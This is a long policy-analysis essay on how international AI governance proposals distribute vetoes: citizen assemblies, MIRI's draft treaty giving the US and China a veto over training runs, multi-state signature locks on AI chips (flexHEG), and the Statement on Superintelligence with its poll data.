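The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, led by the campaigner Rufo Guerreschi, proposed in 2024 that a small group of countries convene an assembly to write an AI treaty. Citizens would directly elect 20 percent of the delegates, and another 5 percent would be chosen at random. The treaty would create a safety agency with the power to ban dangerous AI worldwide, and a joint laboratory costing at least $15 billion.

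Votes would depend mainly on a country's population and GDP, with the weight of GDP falling to zero as more people learned to read and gained internet access. The initiative gives no formula, but if population and GDP counted equally at first and every country took part, the United States would start with roughly 15 percent of the votes and China with roughly 17 percent. Together they would have slightly too few votes to block a decision that required a two-thirds majority. Once only population counted, the American share would drop to about 4 percent.

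The assembly would decide by majority and supermajority. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* proposes that the resulting charter become binding once 65 percent of the participating states have ratified it. With thirteen states, that would be nine, the number the US Constitution required in 1787. But the Constitution bound only the states that ratified it, and Rhode Island stayed out until 1790. A charter that worked the same way would not bind the United States or China until they joined.

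Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* addresses the superpower veto directly. It accepts that American and Chinese participation is crucial for safety but argues that other countries have good reasons to start without them, including the joint laboratory. *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* (Guerreschi, 2024) argues that approval by the great powers should be the goal of the process rather than a condition for beginning it. It cites the Baruch Plan, which needed the approval of every permanent member of the UN Security Council from the start and failed.

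One rule undermines this approach by giving the United States and China a veto over each other's participation. Either may join at any time, but the initiative would suspend whichever country joined first until the other joined too. This prevents either from dominating the assembly, but it also means that China could keep the United States out by staying out itself, and vice versa.

Guerreschi has since turned to a campaign to persuade President Trump to lead an AI treaty jointly with China, a plan that again starts with the two superpowers.

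### A minority with an off-switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, models its decision-making on the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours set up in the early 1950s. A supranational executive called the High Authority ran coal and steel policy. A council of national ministers could restrain it on important questions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it.

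Under the strategy, a similar executive would supervise most of the world's frontier computing power, concentrated in a few sites. It could make routine decisions quickly, without asking every member. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could order a pause or switch off the chips remotely, even if the executive objected. Individual states could still attack the sites as a last resort.

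With 60 members, a 30 percent threshold would let 18 countries use the off-switch. Blocking a proposal under a two-thirds rule would take a similar number, 21, but the off-switch could also stop a system that is already running. Much would depend on how many votes it took to switch the chips back on. The 30 percent figure is only illustrative, and according to the proposal the threshold might have to exceed 50 percent, in which case a minority would no longer have a veto.

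### What a member could stop

Suppose that Chile belongs to each of these projects in turn and objects to a large training run.

| Design | A run inside the joint project | A run by an American company |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Chile can stop it alone only under unanimity | Already banned above the FLOP limit, if the US has joined |
| Blueprint | Depends on what the founders agree | Chile cannot stop it |
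| Guerreschi's assembly | Chile needs many allies, since its population and GDP are small | The safety agency could ban it, if both the US and China have joined |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Chile can stop it with perhaps 30 percent of members | The same off-switch applies, if the US has joined |

A country that hosts the computers is in a stronger position than Chile. If MAGIC built its only laboratory in Singapore, Singapore could stop any training run by cutting off the electricity, whatever the voting rules were.

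## A draft treaty with a US and Chinese veto over training runs

The United States and China are unlikely to join a treaty under which smaller countries could outvote them on AI. One alternative is to give those two countries the vetoes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a 15-article treaty that does this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their treaty would stop AI from becoming much more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

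Scher and colleagues present the draft treaty as an illustration. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and they call their numbers best guesses. But the articles are specific enough for readers to work out what either country could block.

### Limits and approval

The rules depend on the size of the training run. The times below are for the H100 chip, which the draft uses as its unit of computing power.

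| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week | Up to 100 seconds |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | A week to two years | 100 seconds to three hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned unless exempt | More than two years | More than three hours |

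The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold as MAGIC's. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits training compute instead. The threshold is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models' weights are already public, so the draft does not withdraw them, but it allows models that predate the agreement at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

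Countries would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Someone training in secret on a smaller cluster would need two years to complete a run of the banned size. A large data centre could complete one in an afternoon, which is a good reason to require approval before a run starts.

Suppose a French drug company wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s a little over a day. France reports the run to the agreement's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, and gives them the code, a FLOP estimate and supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse or ask for changes.

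The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not limit their grounds for refusing. They represent their governments, so a refusal could have more to do with trade than with safety. France could raise a dispute, but the United States and China would judge it. The technical body could also pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, allowed a developer to start training if the international authority did not respond to a report within 30 days. The authority could extend its review by giving notice. Under the November 2025 draft, a run cannot start until both the United States and China approve it.

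### The Executive Council

An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the agreement. Every "proactive" decision needs consensus, so a proposed change fails if the members disagree. Each member can also veto decisions by the technical body, including exemptions for uses such as medical research or self-driving cars.

The consensus rule covers the budget and the appointment of the Director-General, who runs the technical body for a four-year term. The draft has no fallback if members cannot agree on either. A government that lost interest in the treaty could therefore weaken it without leaving, by refusing to approve a budget or a new Director-General.

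If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can act alone to immediately change the FLOP limits, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either member can end it by withholding consent. In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI describes such changes as lasting 30 days "unless the Council objects". On that reading, an objection could end a change sooner, as could each member's general veto over the technical body. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on day 31.

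The emergency power would be most useful after a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. If someone published a comparable advance, the Director-General could lower the limits the same day. The two governments would then have a month to agree on a permanent change.

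### Three years of deadlock

These vetoes make the limits hard to loosen. If American companies persuaded their government to seek a higher FLOP limit, China could refuse, and the old limit would stay in force. But China could also refuse to lower a limit that had become too high.

The limit would then weaken as algorithms improved, as MAGIC's would under a unanimity rule. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued through three years of deadlock, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model that would take 27 (3^3) times as much computation to train today, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

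| Years without a change | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth at today's efficiency | FLOP limit needed to stay as strict as today's | Cluster limit needed to stay as strict as today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 H100s |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 H100s |

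For comparison, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first being GPT-4. The last column may be more worrying, because after three years a cluster limit as strict as today's would cover a single H100, and after five it would cover some ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think that nobody should monitor home computers, and they doubt that anyone could.

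The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, which the treaty is meant to prevent. The treaty bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. If the ban slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, for example, a 10^24 run after three years would be equivalent to only a 2.2 × 10^24 run now. Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the ban, though how much is hard to guess. The ban would need updating as the field changed, and either Council member could veto an update.

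The inspectors' veto also makes deadlock less harmful than it appears in the table. If China blocked a cut in the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the United States could still impose the stricter limit in practice by refusing to approve any run above 10^23.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP, however, need no approval, so neither country can veto them. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a 10^22 run would match today's 10^24 run after a little over four years. People could then train models as capable as those the treaty now bans, legally and without telling anyone. A veto on lowering this threshold would therefore do more damage than a veto on lowering the higher one.

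### Countries without a veto

Every member other than the United States and China accepts the same limits but has no vote. The Council may invite selected countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information. Any member can request an inspection, suggest an amendment and attend a review conference every three years. Each also has a representative in the division that decides which research to restrict, although the United States or China can veto its decisions. The other members can still forbid training runs on their own soil, as they could without a treaty, but they cannot stop one in the United States or China.

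The two-country veto also covers the equipment for making AI chips. The Dutch company ASML could not ship a chipmaking machine to a South Korean factory without American and Chinese consent, even if the Netherlands and South Korea had both joined the treaty. The rule applies to transfers within a country too, so China could block new equipment for American chip factories.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on practical grounds, arguing that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other countries therefore have to comply for the agreement to work, but they don't need a vote. Most of them depend on trade with at least one of the two leaders. Under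 MIRI's proposal, members would get access to monitored computing power, while holdouts would face export controls, import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, sanctions.

The other reason is speed. If each Council member again has an independent 80 percent chance of voting yes, a change passes 64 percent of the time with two members, 33 percent with five and less than 4 percent with fifteen. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, and leave the membership to negotiation. But the two founders would have to approve any expansion, and they might prefer to keep the Council small because each new member would gain a veto.

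It is less obvious that two rivals would want to run a treaty together. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the US and China to the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, who put their hostility aside to fight Nazi Germany. It describes a plausible future in which one of the two governments is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. But as MIRI says, such coalitions last only as long as the threat. A successful halt would keep superintelligence hypothetical, so the threat would be less visible than the German army was. After ten years without a disaster, a new government in either country might doubt that the halt was worth the AI it was giving up.

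Other governments could fairly call the arrangement rule by two powers. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, but they would set the limits for everyone and decide when to lift them. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting them, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and a globally monitored project to develop AI further. The treaty's articles include none of these conditions. The two governments could agree to raise the limits and build superintelligence together, and no other country would have a vote. This is in tension with the Statement on Superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues quote approvingly and which calls for strong public support before superintelligence is developed.

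The best reply is that other countries already have no say over American or Chinese training runs. A government that mainly fears being harmed by those runs might gladly accept limits on its own small AI industry in return for limits on the American and Chinese industries. It would have more reason to object if it hoped to build advanced AI itself or suspected that the two leaders would eventually share the technology only with each other.

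### Earlier and later versions

The earlier version gave other countries much more power. Its Council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. No member had a veto, and most decisions needed only a majority. With all 15 voting, eight countries could have lowered the FLOP limit over American and Chinese opposition, or kept an emergency change in force beyond 30 days. Every country in the treaty had to accept an amendment to the main text, so any one of them could block it.

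The November 2025 draft removes the small countries' veto over amendments and gives the United States and China a veto over almost everything. The main argument for such a change was already in the notes to the earlier version. Governments might not trust an international body with so much authority, and each would give up less autonomy in a two-country arrangement.

Publications from 2026 keep the newer design. MIRI's summary, from May, has the same thresholds and voting rules but describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, which makes expansion sound less likely. It also suggests that the two countries could first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The conference version by Scher and colleagues, from July, also keeps the thresholds and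 the two-member Council.

Running an existing model needs no approval from the inspectors, however capable the model is. This rule depends on an assumption that is becoming less plausible, and neither update revises it. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research themselves. They warned that once models could do so, governments would need more invasive controls on how people use AI, in addition to controls on training. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now would probably have to restrict more than training.

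### Action against a Council member

If a country suspects another of a violation, it notifies that country, which must explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site. The Council can also rule that a country has broken the agreement, demand that it give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

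The United States or China could block all of this if it were under suspicion. A challenge inspection explicitly needs consensus, and the draft does not require members to step aside from their own cases. A ruling on a violation presumably needs consensus too, though the draft does not define "proactive decision". Each country could also protect its friends. If the United States wanted to inspect a suspected data centre in a country friendly with China, China could block the inspection. An ordinary member without such a friend has no such protection.

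Routine monitoring does not depend on the Council in the same way. Inspectors have continuous access to declared facilities, the United States and China each gather their own intelligence, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both countries. The veto over inspections therefore matters most for secret sites. Even after the Council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, while a 100,000-chip facility would need only three hours to exceed the 10^24 limit.

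*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of AI treaties that predates the draft, argues that regulators in China usually serve political or industry interests. It gives the example of the securities regulator, which blocked the payments company Ant Group's stock market launch at the last minute in 2020 under pressure from central authorities. A Chinese agency enforcing the ban on AI research might be just as responsive to its political leaders. To address this problem, the draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations. That would help at known organisations but would not get American inspectors into a secret laboratory if China refused an inspection.

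Neither country can veto an attack. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "protective actions", which range from sabotaging software to bombing a data centre, without anyone's permission. The member should try sanctions and similar measures first unless the matter is urgent, and it must publish its reasons. The other members agree in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the consensus rule would again help a Council member. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on weak evidence, for example, the United States could block a ruling that the strike was unjustified.

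A Council member can thus block the Council from acting against it, but it cannot block another country from doing so. Scher and colleagues point out that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. They include the clause because they think an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, the attackers were far stronger than the target, and the target had no nuclear weapons. Neither condition holds between the United States and China, so each might well doubt that the other would risk a strike. That doubt would weaken the only penalty that the accused country cannot veto.

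### Amendment and withdrawal

Amendments take effect when the Council members agree. The members must send the proposal to the other countries with an explanation, but those countries do not vote on it, so a country such as Brazil could be bound by rules that changed after it joined.

A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or transfer them to a place the Council approves. It can still face protective actions after it leaves. These terms make sense if one country's withdrawal could endanger everyone, but they remove the protection that a free right to leave usually gives weak states.

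The same terms apply to the United States and China, though it is hard to see who would enforce them. A superpower that left the treaty could keep its chips and start training immediately. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

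They mention several ways to make leaving the treaty harder. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or members could keep important AI hardware in third countries that could seize it. All new AI chips could also have built-in locks, so that a chip stops working unless several countries keep renewing its licence.

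## AI chips that need several states' signatures

Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors can refuse to approve a training run, but other countries still need a way to stop a government that goes ahead anyway. A lock on the chips could do that automatically. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system in which a secure processor on each advanced AI chip enforces rules agreed between states. A small group of states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign any change to the rules. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the report and two companion volumes.

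### Rules inside the chip

The overview volume *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains the basic design, called flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. All data and instructions pass through it, so it can check what the chip is doing and block the chip's operation. The processors on different chips can also exchange records, add up the FLOP of a training run spread across thousands of chips, and halt the run at an agreed limit. Another rule might require safety tests at regular points during training and stop the run if the model did badly.

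No such processor can distinguish every harmful use from legitimate ones. For example, when someone uses a model to search for security flaws in software, the computation looks the same whether they plan to repair the flaws or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, excluding personal devices.

In a milder version of flexHEG, the processor only certifies facts, such as that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and governments decide how to respond to violations. This version gives nobody a new veto, because approvers matter only if the chips enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable than enforced rules, based partly on a simple model of when states would stay in an agreement.

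### Digital signatures

A digital signature proves who approved a computer file. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. Software combines the private key with the file to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed since it was signed. Producing a valid signature without the private key would take an unrealistic amount of computing.

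Many consumer devices already protect their basic software by installing an update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. FlexHEG would replace that signature with those of several governments, and the factory would build the governments' public keys into each guarantee processor.

### The three-month cycle

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other countries, and they want to lower the limit on training runs from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

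1. The three approvers agree on the new limit and write it into an update, which expires after, say, three months.
2. Each approver signs the update with its private key.
3. Data centres load the update. The guarantee processors check it against the three public keys and reject it if a signature is missing.
4. The chips run under the new limit while a clock inside each device counts down.
5. Before the three months are over, the data centres must load either a newer update or a signed extension of the current one. Otherwise the chips lock.

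The chips don't need an internet connection to receive updates, since someone can carry the signed files into the building. Each update specifies how long it remains valid. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the earliest versions, so that everyone gets fixes quickly, and longer once the software is reliable. The approvers could shorten the period again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

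Permissions need to expire because a company that disliked the new limit could otherwise leave the old one in place. The approvers could not rely on an order to stop either, because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could withhold the order. When a permission expires, the owner has to get a new one from the approvers to keep the chip working.

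Requiring several states' signatures does not make new rules take effect at once. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that operators could ignore an update until their current permission ran out. If permissions lasted three months, a company could keep training under a limit of 10^26 FLOP for up to three months after the approvers had lowered it. At the speeds assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 100,000 H100s could complete seven runs of that size in that time. Shorter permissions would reduce the delay but require everyone to renew more often.

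### From a refusal to a shutdown

Any approver can block a rule change by not signing it. Each update expires, so if the approvers have no way to extend the current one, a single government can eventually lock every chip and shut down the whole AI industry by refusing to sign the next. If the old rules instead stayed in force indefinitely, this would be an ordinary veto, like China's veto over the FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty.

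A state whose signature is required could withhold it to demand a higher limit, a share of the profits or something unrelated to AI. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver whose own chips were no longer subject to the rules, because it could disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working. A shutdown could also happen by accident, for example if a coup left nobody able to sign.

In the proposal's basic configuration, changing the rules takes every approver's signature, but extending the current rules takes only some approvers' signatures, such as a majority. This lets each approver veto new rules without letting any one of them lock the chips by refusing an extension.

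### Three approvers and a hostage

Majority renewal works less well with very few approvers. With three, an extension needs two signatures, so if China and the bloc both refuse, the chips lock even if the United States signs. The two could, for example, refuse to renew unless American companies shared their best models. Any two approvers could make similar demands of the third.

The two states that refuse to sign would also lose the use of their own chips, but the United States would lose the most. It has nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power, so in a worldwide lock it would lose more than twice as much as everyone else combined.

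Letting any one approver extend the rules would prevent this, but it would also make cheating possible. Suppose all three sign the stricter 10^25 limit, and one secretly signs an extension of the old 10^26 limit for some of its own data centres. Those chips cannot detect that a newer update exists, so they keep working under the old rules.

Requiring more signatures for renewal makes it harder for approvers to cheat but easier for them to block everyone else. If m of n approvers can extend the rules, then any m can secretly stay on the old ones, and any n − m + 1 can lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. With three approvers, if one signature is enough, a single approver can cheat, but locking the chips takes all three. If all three must sign, cheating takes all three, but a single approver can lock the chips. If two must sign, either abuse takes two approvers.

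Aarne and Petrie suggest some ways around this trade-off. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, though a government might claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit. Each approver could also keep its private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. If that worked, renewal by a single approver would be fairly safe, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

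### Other settings

The first three rows of the table assume that every approver must sign a rule change.

| Setting | Who can block a new restriction? | What happens when nobody agrees? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal by one approver | Any approver | The old rules continue if at least one approver renews them | One approver can secretly stay on the old rules |
| Renewal by a majority | Any approver | The old rules continue if a majority renews them | With three approvers, two can hold the third hostage |
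| Renewal by all | Any approver | All chips lock | One approver can shut down the industry |
| k-of-n voting | Any group with n − k + 1 votes | Depends on the votes needed for renewal | A coalition can write rules against one state |
| Restrictive baseline | Depends on the voting rule | Chips fall back to small or pre-approved uses | Mistakes in the baseline are very hard to correct |
| Rules that can only loosen | New restrictions are impossible | The existing rules continue | Nobody can respond to a newly discovered danger |

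Under k-of-n voting, a change passes with k of the n votes, and some states may have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie imagine that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. They warn that a coalition could use its votes to slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force it to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would give each of them a veto in practice. A state that couldn't predict whether it would be the target or part of the coalition might still accept the risk, because the same rule would let the others restrain a country that became too powerful.

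Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes to block a change, but it needs n − k + 1. With ten votes (n) and a threshold of seven (k), three votes against still leave the seven needed to pass.

The threshold can also depend on the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number, such as the FLOP limit, within a fixed range. But updates can also change who may approve later updates. Under a seven-of-ten rule, seven approvers might be able to remove the other three, so the list of approvers would need to be harder to change than the rest of the software. If every approver must sign, none can be removed without its consent.

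A baseline is a set of minimal permissions that chips keep when their rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline might allow any computation on a small enough cluster, and larger uses that the authorities had already approved, such as running a particular model with its safeguards on. A hospital could keep using its AI system during a dispute. If the baseline were generous enough, expiry would do much less damage, and the approvers might not need a separate procedure for extensions. States might also accept k-of-n voting more readily, although Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would tolerate losing frontier research indefinitely.

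Because approvers cannot take the baseline away, it is also hard to fix. If an approved model turned out to be dangerous, owners could keep running it. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline too technically difficult for the first versions of flexHEG.

Aarne and Petrie use the term "ratchet" for rules that can only loosen. Making updates voluntary could create one, because users would install only the updates that gave them more freedom, and nobody would need to fear a future crackdown. After a serious AI accident, for example, governments might ban all large computations on new chips and add exceptions as they learned which were safe. But a ratchet could not tighten the FLOP limit as algorithms improved, so the limit would become less effective, as it would during a deadlock under MIRI's treaty.

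### Should every approver have a veto?

Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the power to shut down the industry as desirable. They write that AI development could then continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders, and that one could see this requirement as justified because the consequences are global and potentially existential. The threat of a shutdown might help a country that had fallen behind negotiate a slower pace, a share of the benefits or access to the leader's technology. Aarne and Petrie would not expect approvers to use such a veto regularly.

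The idea is more practical if the lock applies only to chips used for research and development. Chips that run existing services could fall back to a baseline that does not permit such research, so a refusal would stop the development of new models while existing services kept running. This boundary may be hard to maintain. Aarne and Petrie observe that AI systems already appear to speed up progress in algorithms, so running an approved model could help to build the next one.

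The main drawback of requiring every signature is that the most risk-tolerant approver decides how strict new rules can be. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and one approver wants to cut it to 10^24, another to 10^25, and the third sees no need for a cut, the limit stays at 10^26. Adding a fourth approver cannot help unless it changes the third's mind, and the fourth may tolerate even more risk. Aarne and Petrie accept this drawback in exchange for protection against abuse, because a large and varied group is unlikely to agree on a rule that serves only one country's political aims.

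The effect depends on the renewal rule, though. If a single approver can extend the 10^26 limit alone, the third approver can keep it in force indefinitely. If renewal takes all three signatures, the most cautious approver can refuse to extend the limit unless the others agree to lower it. The result would depend on who could bear a shutdown longest, which would favor a cautious country with few AI chips. Making shutdown the default is therefore better for those who think AI is moving too fast, provided they are willing to let the shutdown happen.

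The same hardware could also require signatures for each large training run. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that need approval from any one of several governments, a majority or all of them. If any one signature is enough, a company refused by one government can go to another, so no single government has a veto. If all must sign, each government can stop the run, much as the American and Chinese inspectors can in MIRI's treaty, but without entering the data centre.

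### Which states could be approvers?

Aarne and Petrie leave the list open but expect it to consist of major states or blocs with considerable negotiating leverage. The United States and China are the obvious candidates. Among other states, much of the leverage comes from the chip supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that this chain depends on ASML in the Netherlands and on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

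Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore ask for a place on the list in return for their cooperation. They would need to ask before production began, because the factory builds the public keys into the chips and later additions would need the existing approvers' consent. According to Aarne and Petrie, no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. A state that built one could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors.

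Smaller countries could share one approver's seat. They would need a voting rule among themselves, and in a large bloc that decided by majority, each member would have little influence over the signature. A country outside every bloc would have no vote, but its AI chips would lock along with everyone else's.

China would have to trust the hardware first, and it is already suspicious of American chips. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors that could give the United States access, which Nvidia denies having built. Aarne and Petrie propose a public design that experts from both sides review or develop together. If that failed, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and a chip would work only when the two processors agreed. The second processor would raise the cost, perhaps from 5 percent of the AI chip's price to 10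 percent.

Spreading the power to disable AI chips across several jurisdictions is meant to reassure states that would never accept sole American control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that such proposals exist only as concepts, without detailed designs.

### The state of the hardware in late 2026

Ansari rates flexHEG as technically plausible but still in need of research and development. Ansari gives the lowest rating, "speculative", to shared cryptographic approval of training runs. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated blog post, describes a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding that month, but says that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written.

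Products on the market do some of the checking such a system would need, but none of them lock chips. Nvidia sells an optional monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that includes cryptographic checks on the integrity of customers' chips. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no kill switches or hardware tracking.

American lawmakers are mainly interested in smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been illegally diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which criticises the bill, quotes a March committee version that would give the government up to a year to impose this requirement. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's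 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November Congress was considering including the bill in its annual defence legislation.

Such checks could be a step toward flexHEG. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that they could later help monitor international AI agreements, though they detect violations rather than prevent them. Under the American bill, only the US government would receive the information, and no foreign government's signature would be required.

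Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction, but that now looks out of reach. They estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to build guarantee processors into all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers began in January 2027, chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older chips in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding separate components to existing chips could be faster, but would still require cooperation from chip designers or data-centre operators.

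## Public consent: the Statement on Superintelligence and citizens' assemblies

The designs described so far give their vetoes to governments. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in October 2025, calls for a ban that the public could keep in place. The one-sentence statement would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". FLI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, did not describe how governments would enforce the ban, a question that MIRI's draft treaty addresses.

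The first signatories were an unusual coalition. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince and his wife Meghan, the AI pioneer Hinton and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, and Rost (2026) later reported over 133,000 in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. That is about one person in 60,000 worldwide, and a petition doesn't count the people who disagree with it, so the total is weak evidence of public opinion.

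Both conditions must hold before the ban can end, so the public could keep a design illegal even if every expert considered it safe. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a demand for adequate safety measures. His description covers only the scientific condition.

### The poll published with the statement

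FLI released a poll at the same time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks.

Thirty percent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superintelligence, and another 34 percent would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Together they make up the 64 percent in FLI's headline. Sixteen percent accepted development under current conditions, 16 percent were ambivalent, and the remaining 4 percent were presumably unsure.

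The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the status quo at only 5 percent, the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". By subtraction, another 11 percent were content to leave it to normal business processes, which also fairly describes the status quo. Including them would raise the figure to 16 percent, still a small minority.

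The 64 percent figure also doesn't measure support for the statement itself, although thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports it as agreement with the text. The answers covered proof of safety and a permanent ban, and respondents didn't have to say whether a system proven safe should also need public approval. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and the companies fourth. A preference for scientists and regulators to decide does not show that respondents want a vote.

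### American polls in 2026

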